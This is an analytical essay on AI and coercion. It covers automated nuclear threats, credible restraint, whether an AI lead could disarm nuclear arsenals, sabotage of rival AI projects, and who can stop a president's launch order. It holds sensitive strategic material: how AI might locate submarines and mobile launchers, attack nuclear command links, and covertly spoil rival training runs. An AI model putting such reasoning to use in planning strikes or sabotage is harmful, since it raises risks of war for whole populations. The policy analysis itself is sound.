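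These experiments measure what people say about an imaginary crisis in which intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. A real challenger's hardest task would be to prove this to its enemies, and to prove that it had no secret way to switch the system off. The experiments also used a trigger that is easy for a machine to detect. Sensors can detect a missile, but it is less obvious how a machine would judge whether a government had handed over a province in good faith or stopped helping rebels. Automation therefore seems better suited to protecting land that an aggressor has just taken than to extracting new concessions.

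An automated launch system would also expose the challenger to the risk of an accident. In the first experiment, people thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, although the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. Some fear of accidents helps the challenger in brinkmanship, but an actual accident would not. China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command.

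A government with graded AI weapons would have less need for such a device, because it could carry out its threats without losing much. It might still find automation useful, though. For example, a program could lengthen a country's power cuts by an hour each day until the country's government signed an agreement, and a leader could tell the victims that pleading was pointless. If the program made a mistake, engineers could at least turn the power back on. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether their results extend to non-nuclear threats.

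### Believing the promise

As with nuclear threats, a target also has to believe that giving in will keep it safe. If complying only lowers the chance of the attack on the power grid from 80 to 60 per cent, the target avoids an expected loss of 6 but gives up 10, so it should refuse even a threat it believes. A government that can attack cheaply and deny responsibility can easily make threats, but will struggle to convince a target that it won't attack after the target complies.

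The strongest state has the same trouble reassuring its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They ask because frightened rivals might attack before the United States gained the advantage.

A government could commit not to trample others in two ways. It could send costly signals, which require it to give something up either now or if it breaks its word. It could also offer foreclosure guarantees, which are measures that would make trampling others difficult or impossible even if it wanted to.

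Paying a cost up front does not help much. A peaceful government would pay to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one would pay too, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. The cost has to depend on what the government does later. Let G be what an aggressive government would gain by trampling its rivals and m the penalty it would suffer for breaking its promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the promise is credible only if

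m ≥ G

If G is 500, the promise is worthless when the penalty is reputational damage of 50, but both kinds of government will keep it when the penalty is 500 or more. Rivals can then rely on the promise even though they still cannot tell which kind of government they are facing.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why it is hard to make m large enough. The first, the "power shift problem", is that advanced AI could make a country so rich and strong that a penalty that looks severe today would seem trivial, and other states might no longer be able to impose it. The second, the "type shift problem", is that intentions change. A new president may not share the views of the one who made the promise, and the same president may think differently once domination becomes possible.

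Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems if they worked. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design decisive new weapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that helped invent something harmless might also have provided the knowledge for a weapon. Stalin objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason, since the Americans would still have known how to build atomic bombs after giving them up.

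Patell and Guest nevertheless propose several measures, which they think would work best together. The easiest is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. This would be more a signal than a guarantee, because someone could rewrite the document or retrain the model.

Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force, but it would need to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

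A more radical measure would place many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than the gains from domination. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack both its rival and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

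The most ambitious proposals rely on machines for enforcement. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Both sides would have reasons to fool its sensors, and it would reassure nobody if the United States also kept plenty of ordinary weapons. A simpler version would disable a missile that crossed into a rival's airspace, since a computer can work out its location much more easily than who started a war. Patell and Guest also consider a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. This would work like an automated nuclear threat, except that it would punish its owner, and a false alarm could again be disastrous.

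Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, but they think real rivals will be much less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to trample others. The overall danger is 6 per cent. If the rival would risk a war only to avoid a danger above 5 per cent, the United States could reassure it enough by lowering the last figure to 35 per cent, which would bring the danger down to 4.2 per cent. It would not have to prove that it is harmless. The reassurance might not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

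This is a reasonable argument about trampling, but a government could keep that promise and still use AI for smaller kinds of coercion. An active shield might stop a first strike, but it wouldn't prevent a diplomat from making a veiled threat against another country's power grid during a trade negotiation.

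## How much restraint comes from fear of retaliation, and would it survive a large lead in AI?

A country that doubts a rival's promises can protect itself by being able to hit back. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that this requires nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's attack, which is called a second-strike capability. If both sides' weapons are vulnerable, each has a reason to shoot first in a crisis, before its own are destroyed. That reason disappears when both have a second-strike capability, so both can wait.

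To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each one. Missing one could be disastrous, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, as Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

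A second-strike capability also limits what a stronger state can demand. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are a thousand times the size of North Korea's. But the United States cannot force Russia or North Korea to give up vital interests, such as territory or the government's survival, because either could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

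This protection extends to allies only as far as the nuclear state would plausibly fight for them, and de Gaulle doubted that the United States would. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. Well over a hundred countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally that has promised to defend them.

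### Retaliation by other means

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why nuclear powers have held back against opponents not protected by nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union fought rebels in Afghanistan for nine years, lost about 15,000 soldiers and withdrew in 1989 without using a nuclear weapon. The United States was arming the rebels but was very unlikely to fight a nuclear war for them.

A weak state may still be able to do serious harm with ordinary weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, twelve years before North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, just as the Soviet army could have attacked Western Europe in the late 1940s. This was one reason for caution,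 although a visit by former president Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal before anyone had to decide. Few weak states have a target like Seoul within range of their weapons.

Sechser and Fuhrmann expect a nuclear attack to provoke hostile alliances and new nuclear programmes, but a conventional invasion or a crisis can provoke them too. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, and China decided in January 1955 to build a bomb, during a crisis with the United States over islands near Taiwan. But alliances and bomb programmes take years to have much effect, so they would do little to restrain a ruler who expected to be unassailable by then.

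### What three attackers expected

Several states without nuclear weapons have attacked the forces or territory of nuclear-armed states. Their reasoning shows that some of these governments had little fear of a nuclear response.

China sent its army into Korea against American troops in October 1950, when the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and had used two in war five years earlier. In September, the Chinese general Nie Rongzhen had told the Indian ambassador that the Americans might kill a few million people with atomic bombs, but that China lived on its farms, where bombs could do little. China also had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union, which had a few atomic bombs and a large army facing Western Europe. China's leaders seem to have thought an atomic attack possible and decided that the country could bear it.

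Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in October 1973 to recover land that Israel had captured in 1967, although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then. Egypt planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the Sinai peninsula under cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, and then negotiate. An attack on that scale did not threaten Israel's survival, so a nuclear response was unlikely. Historians disagree about whether Israel's bomb was one reason Egypt's plan was so limited, because the Egyptian army was too weak to go much further anyway.

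Argentina's rulers gave the matter the least thought. When they seized the Falklands in 1982, they did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the government, said during the war that he had judged a British military response very unlikely.

In Korea, American leaders had reason to fear that an atomic attack on China would bring the Soviet Union into the war. Israel had to consider Soviet support for Egypt and Syria. Britain had nothing similar to fear from Argentina, so its restraint must have had another cause. China, Egypt, Syria and Argentina also relied to some extent on the stakes being too small for a nuclear response. A state with advanced AI might have many smaller ways to respond, so a weak country could no longer count on low stakes to protect it.

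### Could AI find and disarm a nuclear arsenal?

Other nuclear powers could restrain a state with a monopoly on advanced AI only if their weapons would survive its attack. Nikita Lalwani describes three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the links that carry launch orders, and building defences that stop any remaining missiles. She and Winter-Levy expect all three to remain very hard. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make all three affordable.

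Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could make them easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale imagines large fleets of radar and laser satellites finding submarines, which underwater drones would then follow.

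Tracking submarines this way is difficult in practice. Radar picks up a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that underwater drones will have enough power or good enough communications to track submarines continuously. Defenders can also play recorded submarine sounds underwater as decoys, or keep their real submarines in well-guarded waters near home.

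The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but according to Winter-Levy, the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming attack.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to searching vast numbers of satellite images for these trucks, which could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. But the trucks can move while the attacking missile is in flight. If a truck can drive in any direction at 20 kilometres an hour and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed makes the area four times as large.

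The attacker can use the same geometry. Pimpale writes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would cut the area to a ninth. But the defender can make the search harder with netting, tunnels and dummy trucks, which are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Missiles in fixed silos are easier targets, so the defender depends more on launching them before the attack lands.

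An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Winter-Levy thinks AI could matter most here, through cyberattacks, but that the danger is very hard to assess. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, many of which duplicate each other's work. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered test might look like the start of a nuclear war.

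Even a successful attack on the command system might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Goldstein and Salib add that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although someone might hack the systems that transmit orders.

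Missile defence has about half an hour to stop warheads travelling at twenty times the speed of sound. Decoys cost much less than the interceptors a defender would waste on them. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not a Russian attack.

### The price of a shield

Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented all this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building a shield is a losing strategy. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the state with the shield would win.

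That would be a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal, and the missile might carry several warheads and decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs looks hard to achieve on the figures Pimpale gives for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration make up roughly half of one company's spending and 70 per cent of the other's. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production. In support of this, Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

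His conclusion could still be right even if the numbers are wrong, because a country that AI had made several times richer than its rivals could afford to spend more on each interceptor than they spent on each missile.

But even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and a state could smuggle a weapon into an enemy port. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which might disrupt the climate badly enough to ruin the attacker too.

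### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, but they see reasons to think the weapons might be quite resistant because they are old, simple and scattered. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more confident that the weapons would resist, unless AI improves extremely fast.

The calculation about 100 launchers assumed that the attacker's chances against each one were independent, which is doubtful. One breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine at once, and one trick the attacker failed to notice might save dozens of launchers. An attacker therefore cannot work out its chances by studying launchers one at a time, and it cannot rehearse the whole attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, let alone act on it.

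People also disagree about whether the attack has to be perfect. Most academics who study deterrence think it does, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long been to try to limit the damage, because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing twenty. Suppose full retaliation would do the attacker 10,000 units of harm and domination would be worth 500. With a 10 per cent chance of full retaliation, the expected loss is 1,000, so the attack is not worthwhile. If AI reduced the harm from the worst retaliation to 2,000, the expected loss would be 200. A leader who decided by this calculation alone would then attack, even though the chance of retaliation was the same as before.

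Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. The shield of satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes would take years to build, and rivals would see it going up. But an AI system that made better use of intelligence the United States already collects might give no visible warning. This seems more dangerous to me than the shield, because rivals would not know they needed new decoys.

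A state that saw its deterrent weakening could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but Pimpale expects that the state leading in AI could counter each one for less than it cost to build. The two states could also negotiate limits on satellites, interceptors or military computing, but he doubts the leading state would agree, because only the weaker one would gain.

A state that fears losing its arsenal could become dangerous long before anyone is able to destroy it. Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in risky ways, such as automating early warning or launch decisions. The United States is fairly confident, and in 2022 it declared that it would keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed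 nuclear torpedoes and bombers. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting.

He offers this as theory, because there is hardly any evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people tend to trust a new system too much. If he is right, a large American lead in AI could push frightened rivals into relying on machines that are not ready. Those rivals could still retaliate, but they would also be more likely to start a war by mistake.

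### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to deter a state from acquiring an AI monopoly in the first place, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centre.

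Rivals would have a motive to sabotage a state's AI project whether it went well or badly. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position because their projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what is happening inside the centres.

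*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a regime may arise by default, but says its stability depends on each side being able to monitor the other's projects well enough and to sabotage them. Both abilities could improve with effort. Monitoring may be harder than sabotage, since a decisive software advance might look from outside like another month of heavy computing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether sabotage would stay easy, because large government-backed projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

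A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would also be hard to believe, because it would mean attacking the home territory of a nuclear power, which is what a second strike is meant to deter. Winter-Levy points out that states know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad life would be if a rival won the AI race. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The best-known acts of sabotage have been against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981.

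Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, as are other cheap and deniable attacks. It might delay the leader by months, which could matter if the lead is only a few months. But Pimpale warns that it would have to come early, before the leader had trained AI systems good enough to keep it ahead.

### Four years for the bomb, months for AI

The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did. The measured leads in AI are much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best closed models, which companies sell access to, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for the research group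 Epoch AI, using tests of hacking and other cybersecurity skills.

| Follower | What the comparison measures | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | First atomic test | 49 months |
| GLM-5.3 (China), October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Amazon Ergo (United States), December 2026 | General ability | 177 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

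Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

These figures are a rough guide to one country's lead over another. They leave out models that companies have not released, which a government would care about most. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The figures also leave out any closed Chinese models that are better than the open ones, and such models would make the real gap shorter.

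A lead in AI also differs from a lead in nuclear weapons. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no bomb, whereas a country three months behind in AI has a slightly worse version of what the leader has. If AI keeps improving at a steady pace, a three-month lead seems unlikely to give anyone a monopoly.

A small lead might become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its systems become able to do most of the research, and that this makes progress ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old rate. If the follower then also speeds up tenfold, it remains three months behind, but the difference in ability is ten times larger than before.

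The follower may not speed up as much, because AI researchers need chips to run on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If the follower's progress became only four times faster, then a year after the leader's breakthrough the leader would have made 120 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 36. The gap would equal seven years of progress at the old rate, and it would still be growing.

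The numbers in this example are invented, and research may not speed up this smoothly. Experiments take time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own work in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that the models did best at coding and data analysis but fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting results. If those skills remain scarce, human researchers will continue to limit the pace of research.

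A large gap in ability would still have to last long enough for the leader to use it. The United States had too few bombs and aircraft to exploit its nuclear monopoly for most of the four years it lasted. A satellite network might take two years to build even with brilliant designs, and a follower three months behind could start building its own long before the first was finished. Software does not need factories, however, and a leader that could break into its rivals' networks within weeks might lengthen a short lead by using it to slow them down.

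## Can the people in a nuclear chain of command stop a leader?

A country that cannot retaliate might still be safe from a nuclear attack if the people ordered to carry it out refused. An American president needs officers to accept the order, pass it on and turn the keys, so it seems plausible that one of them would stop a president who had become a tyrant or lost his mind.

People in the US nuclear chain of command have little legal power to stop the president. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Advisers may object, but the president does not have to consult them.

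### From the president to the crew

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the football, which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. To give an order, the president contacts a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, and reads out a code from a plastic card called the biscuit. The code confirms only the caller's identity, so a president who was drunk or poorly informed would still pass the check.

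*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how officers at the command centre then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews check the message against a sealed card from their own safe.

| Stage | Who acts | Time needed | What a refusal could do |
|---|---|---|---|
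| Decision | President | Under 10 minutes if enemy missiles are on their way; no limit for a first strike | Advisers have no veto |
| Sending the order | Officers at the command centre | About 1 minute | Delay the order, or stop it unless the president finds someone else to send it |
| Land-based missiles | Five crews of two for each squadron of 50 missiles | As little as 2 minutes | Nothing, unless four of the five crews refuse |
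| Submarine missiles | Captain and three other officers | About 15 minutes | Any of the four could stop that submarine's launch |

The land-based missiles could be in the air about three minutes after the president gave the order, and nobody can recall them once they launch. Five crews control each squadron's missiles. Both members of a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. If each crew independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81 per cent of the time. Even if the chance of refusal were 80 per cent, they would launch about a quarter of the time.

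The crews would also have little reason to refuse, because in their underground bunkers they would not know why the president had given the order or whether the United States was under attack. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council staff member, told the Senate in 2017 that people in the chain of command presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the proper channels.

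Only the officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to question an order, and they would have time to do so if the president called without warning. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own staff why the president was waking him about nuclear weapons. He thinks the right response to an unexplained order is to ask for more information rather than to refuse.

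### Locks against the wrong people

Most nuclear safeguards exist to stop anyone from using a weapon without the president's approval. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to act together, so a single officer cannot launch a missile or tamper with a warhead. Permissive action links, which Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* dates to the 1960s, are coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The codes arrive with the order, so a crew that wanted to start a war by itself would not have them.

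These safeguards do not stop a president who orders a launch. A genuine order includes the codes, and the two-person rule then requires both officers to carry it out.

Feaver's "always/never" problem helps explain why. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) describes it this way: leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off when they haven't. The two aims conflict because adding locks makes a weapon safer from a rogue officer but gives an enemy a better chance of destroying it before anyone can fire it. Both aims rest on the assumption that the leader's order is right, so an officer who blocks a president's order, however mad, has caused a failure of "always". The military would therefore see a safeguard against the president as a defect in the deterrent.

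### A rule meant to hold back the generals

President Truman did not personally give the order that led to the bombing of Hiroshima. The secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved a directive to drop the first bomb and then more "as soon as made ready". Truman heard about Hiroshima over lunch aboard a ship. Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, later described the president's part as "one of noninterference".

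On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Presidential control of the bomb began with this order to stop using it. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, but Truman also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

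The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the weapons from the army to a civilian commission, which could release them only on the president's order. Custody mattered because the bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for military custody during the Berlin blockade, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The National Security Council made the president's control formal policy in September 1948.

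President Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack might cut him off from his forces, so between 1956 and 1959 he approved instructions that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, apparently even if only one of them was responsible. Later presidents took back the commanders' advance authority as communications and warning systems improved. Knight-Boyle dates the last known case of such authority to 1992. Until 1997, submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside.

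Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks, when the danger seemed to come from the president's subordinates. The main argument for it today is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack.

### Has anyone ever refused?

No subordinate is known to have refused a president's order to launch a nuclear strike. People who believe that the chain of command would restrain a president rely on a few episodes in which someone worried about such an order or talked about what they would do if one came.

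Late in 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to command a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Although he had not refused an order, the air force took him off the course and later discharged him, on the grounds that a launch officer did not need to know. His dismissal shows that the air force wanted crews who would not ask, though one case does not show how other officers would behave. Removing people like Hering made a refusal at the bottom of the chain less likely.

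Hering's question became more pressing in 1974, when President Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically as the Watergate scandal ended his presidency. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order. If the story is true, a cabinet member distrusted the president enough to try to add a check on his orders. But Schlesinger had no legal power to require this, and Knight-Boyle notes that commanders had no duty to obey him. Nixon never gave a nuclear order, so we do not know whether commanders would have checked first.

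In November 2017, after President Trump had threatened North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. Feaver testified that a president who woke the military to demand a strike would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down. Kehler said he would have refused an illegal order. A senator asked what would happen after a commander told the president he was not ready to proceed, and Kehler replied that he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said the president could replace a commander or defence secretary who resisted. Senator Ed Markey concluded that the country should not be "trusting the generals to be a check on the President".

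Four days later General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, told a conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and the two of them would then work out other options. This is the most reassuring statement on record because it came from the officer best placed to object, but Hyten promised only to steer the president towards a lawful strike. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

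General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack, and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. Later that year he told Congress that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. His job would have been to help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its consequences. Milley could have insisted on being part of the conversation, and that might have been enough to calm an angry president, but he did not claim a veto.

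The two men most often credited with preventing a nuclear war were not defying a national leader, since neither had received an order from Moscow to fire. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In 1962, according to later recollections, Vasili Arkhipov talked a Soviet submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were harassing the submarine. Both cases suggest that an individual's judgement can matter a great deal when orders are absent or unclear.

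Presidents have also had to restrain their own commanders. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the air force's plans assumed early atomic strikes on Chinese airfields, but Eisenhower insisted on using conventional weapons first. In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of every president's experience with nuclear command, Kos finds that most were horrified by the nuclear war plans they inherited. They consulted their advisers but did not always follow their advice.

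A president might also decide against giving an order because he expected his officers to refuse, which would leave no trace in the record. This may have happened, but the known episodes give little sign of it.

### When is an order illegal?

American officers must obey legal orders and disobey illegal ones. An officer who disobeys a legal order in the mistaken belief that it is illegal risks up to five years in prison in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime.

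To be legal, an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. Lawyers check prepared plans against these rules before a president can choose one, although whether an attack is necessary still depends on the situation. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, September 2026) quoted Pentagon testimony that the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. If that means more prepared plans, presidents will less often need a new one, which would take time and another legal review.

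War makes almost any order easier to defend. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Weaver is not very worried that a president might go mad on an ordinary day and start a nuclear war, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically during a war.

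Plainly criminal orders are the easiest to refuse. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, observes that military doctrine tells officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but gives them no comparable rule for harder cases. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. They have a point, because officers who felt free to reject a president's lawful but foolish orders might also reject sensible ones. Because a democracy needs its military to obey, the military is a poor safeguard against an elected leader.

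### How other countries divide control

Researchers have usually sorted nuclear command systems into two types. In an assertive system, political leaders keep tight control of the weapons, while in a delegative one, military commanders have the authority and the means to use them. Arceneaux points out that every state has to hand over control at some point to use its weapons, so he classifies systems by when this happens.

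| System | When commanders get the ability to use the weapons |
|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis |

He expects the choice to depend on whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to its government are, and how independent its military is. Pakistan, for example, has reason to delegate early because India's larger army might overrun its weapons.

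Delegating launch authority increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, but it does not make a leader easier to stop, because that requires people whose refusal would prevent one. A tightly centralised system may have very few people in either group.

Some systems require the consent of more than one person. In Pakistan, a committee of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister, officially decides on nuclear use. In practice the army dominates nuclear policy, so the generals' agreement probably matters more than the civilians'. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase, but outsiders disagree about whether the president needs the other two to agree.

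Britain and the United States once shared control in a stronger form. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither could use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, so the only nuclear attacks in history had the consent of both governments. The agreement lapsed after the war, and Truman refused to sign another that would limit his freedom.

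From 1959 to 1963 Britain also hosted sixty American-built Thor missiles, which needed two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by a British officer. This was a check on both leaders, because the two officers answered to different governments and neither leader could dismiss the other's officer. An American missile crew also has two keys, but both officers answer to the president. The check was limited, since either government could still have attacked with weapons it controlled alone.

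### Could Congress add a second key?

As of December 2026, American law still leaves the decision to the president. In 2025 Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. A separate bill from Representative Scott Peters would require the defence secretary to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Neither has become law, and Dumbacher thinks such bills are unlikely to advance. The Markey–Lieu bill has no Republican cosponsors, according to *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a Resistbot petition in favour of the bill.

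The war with Iran made the question urgent. On 7 April 2026 Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in to his demands. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), an advocacy group, took this and remarks by Vice President Vance as a hint that the United States might use nuclear weapons, and called on Congress to intervene. In May Slovic and McDermott (2026) appealed to senior officials as well as Congress in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* takes the bleaker view that only Trump's own mind and morality constrain him. No nuclear strike followed, but no public evidence shows that anyone in the chain of command prevented one.

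According to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026), both houses of Congress voted in June to withdraw American troops from the war, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the fighting continued. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* recommends cutting off funding instead. That might end a long war, but Congress could not do it in the three minutes a launch takes.

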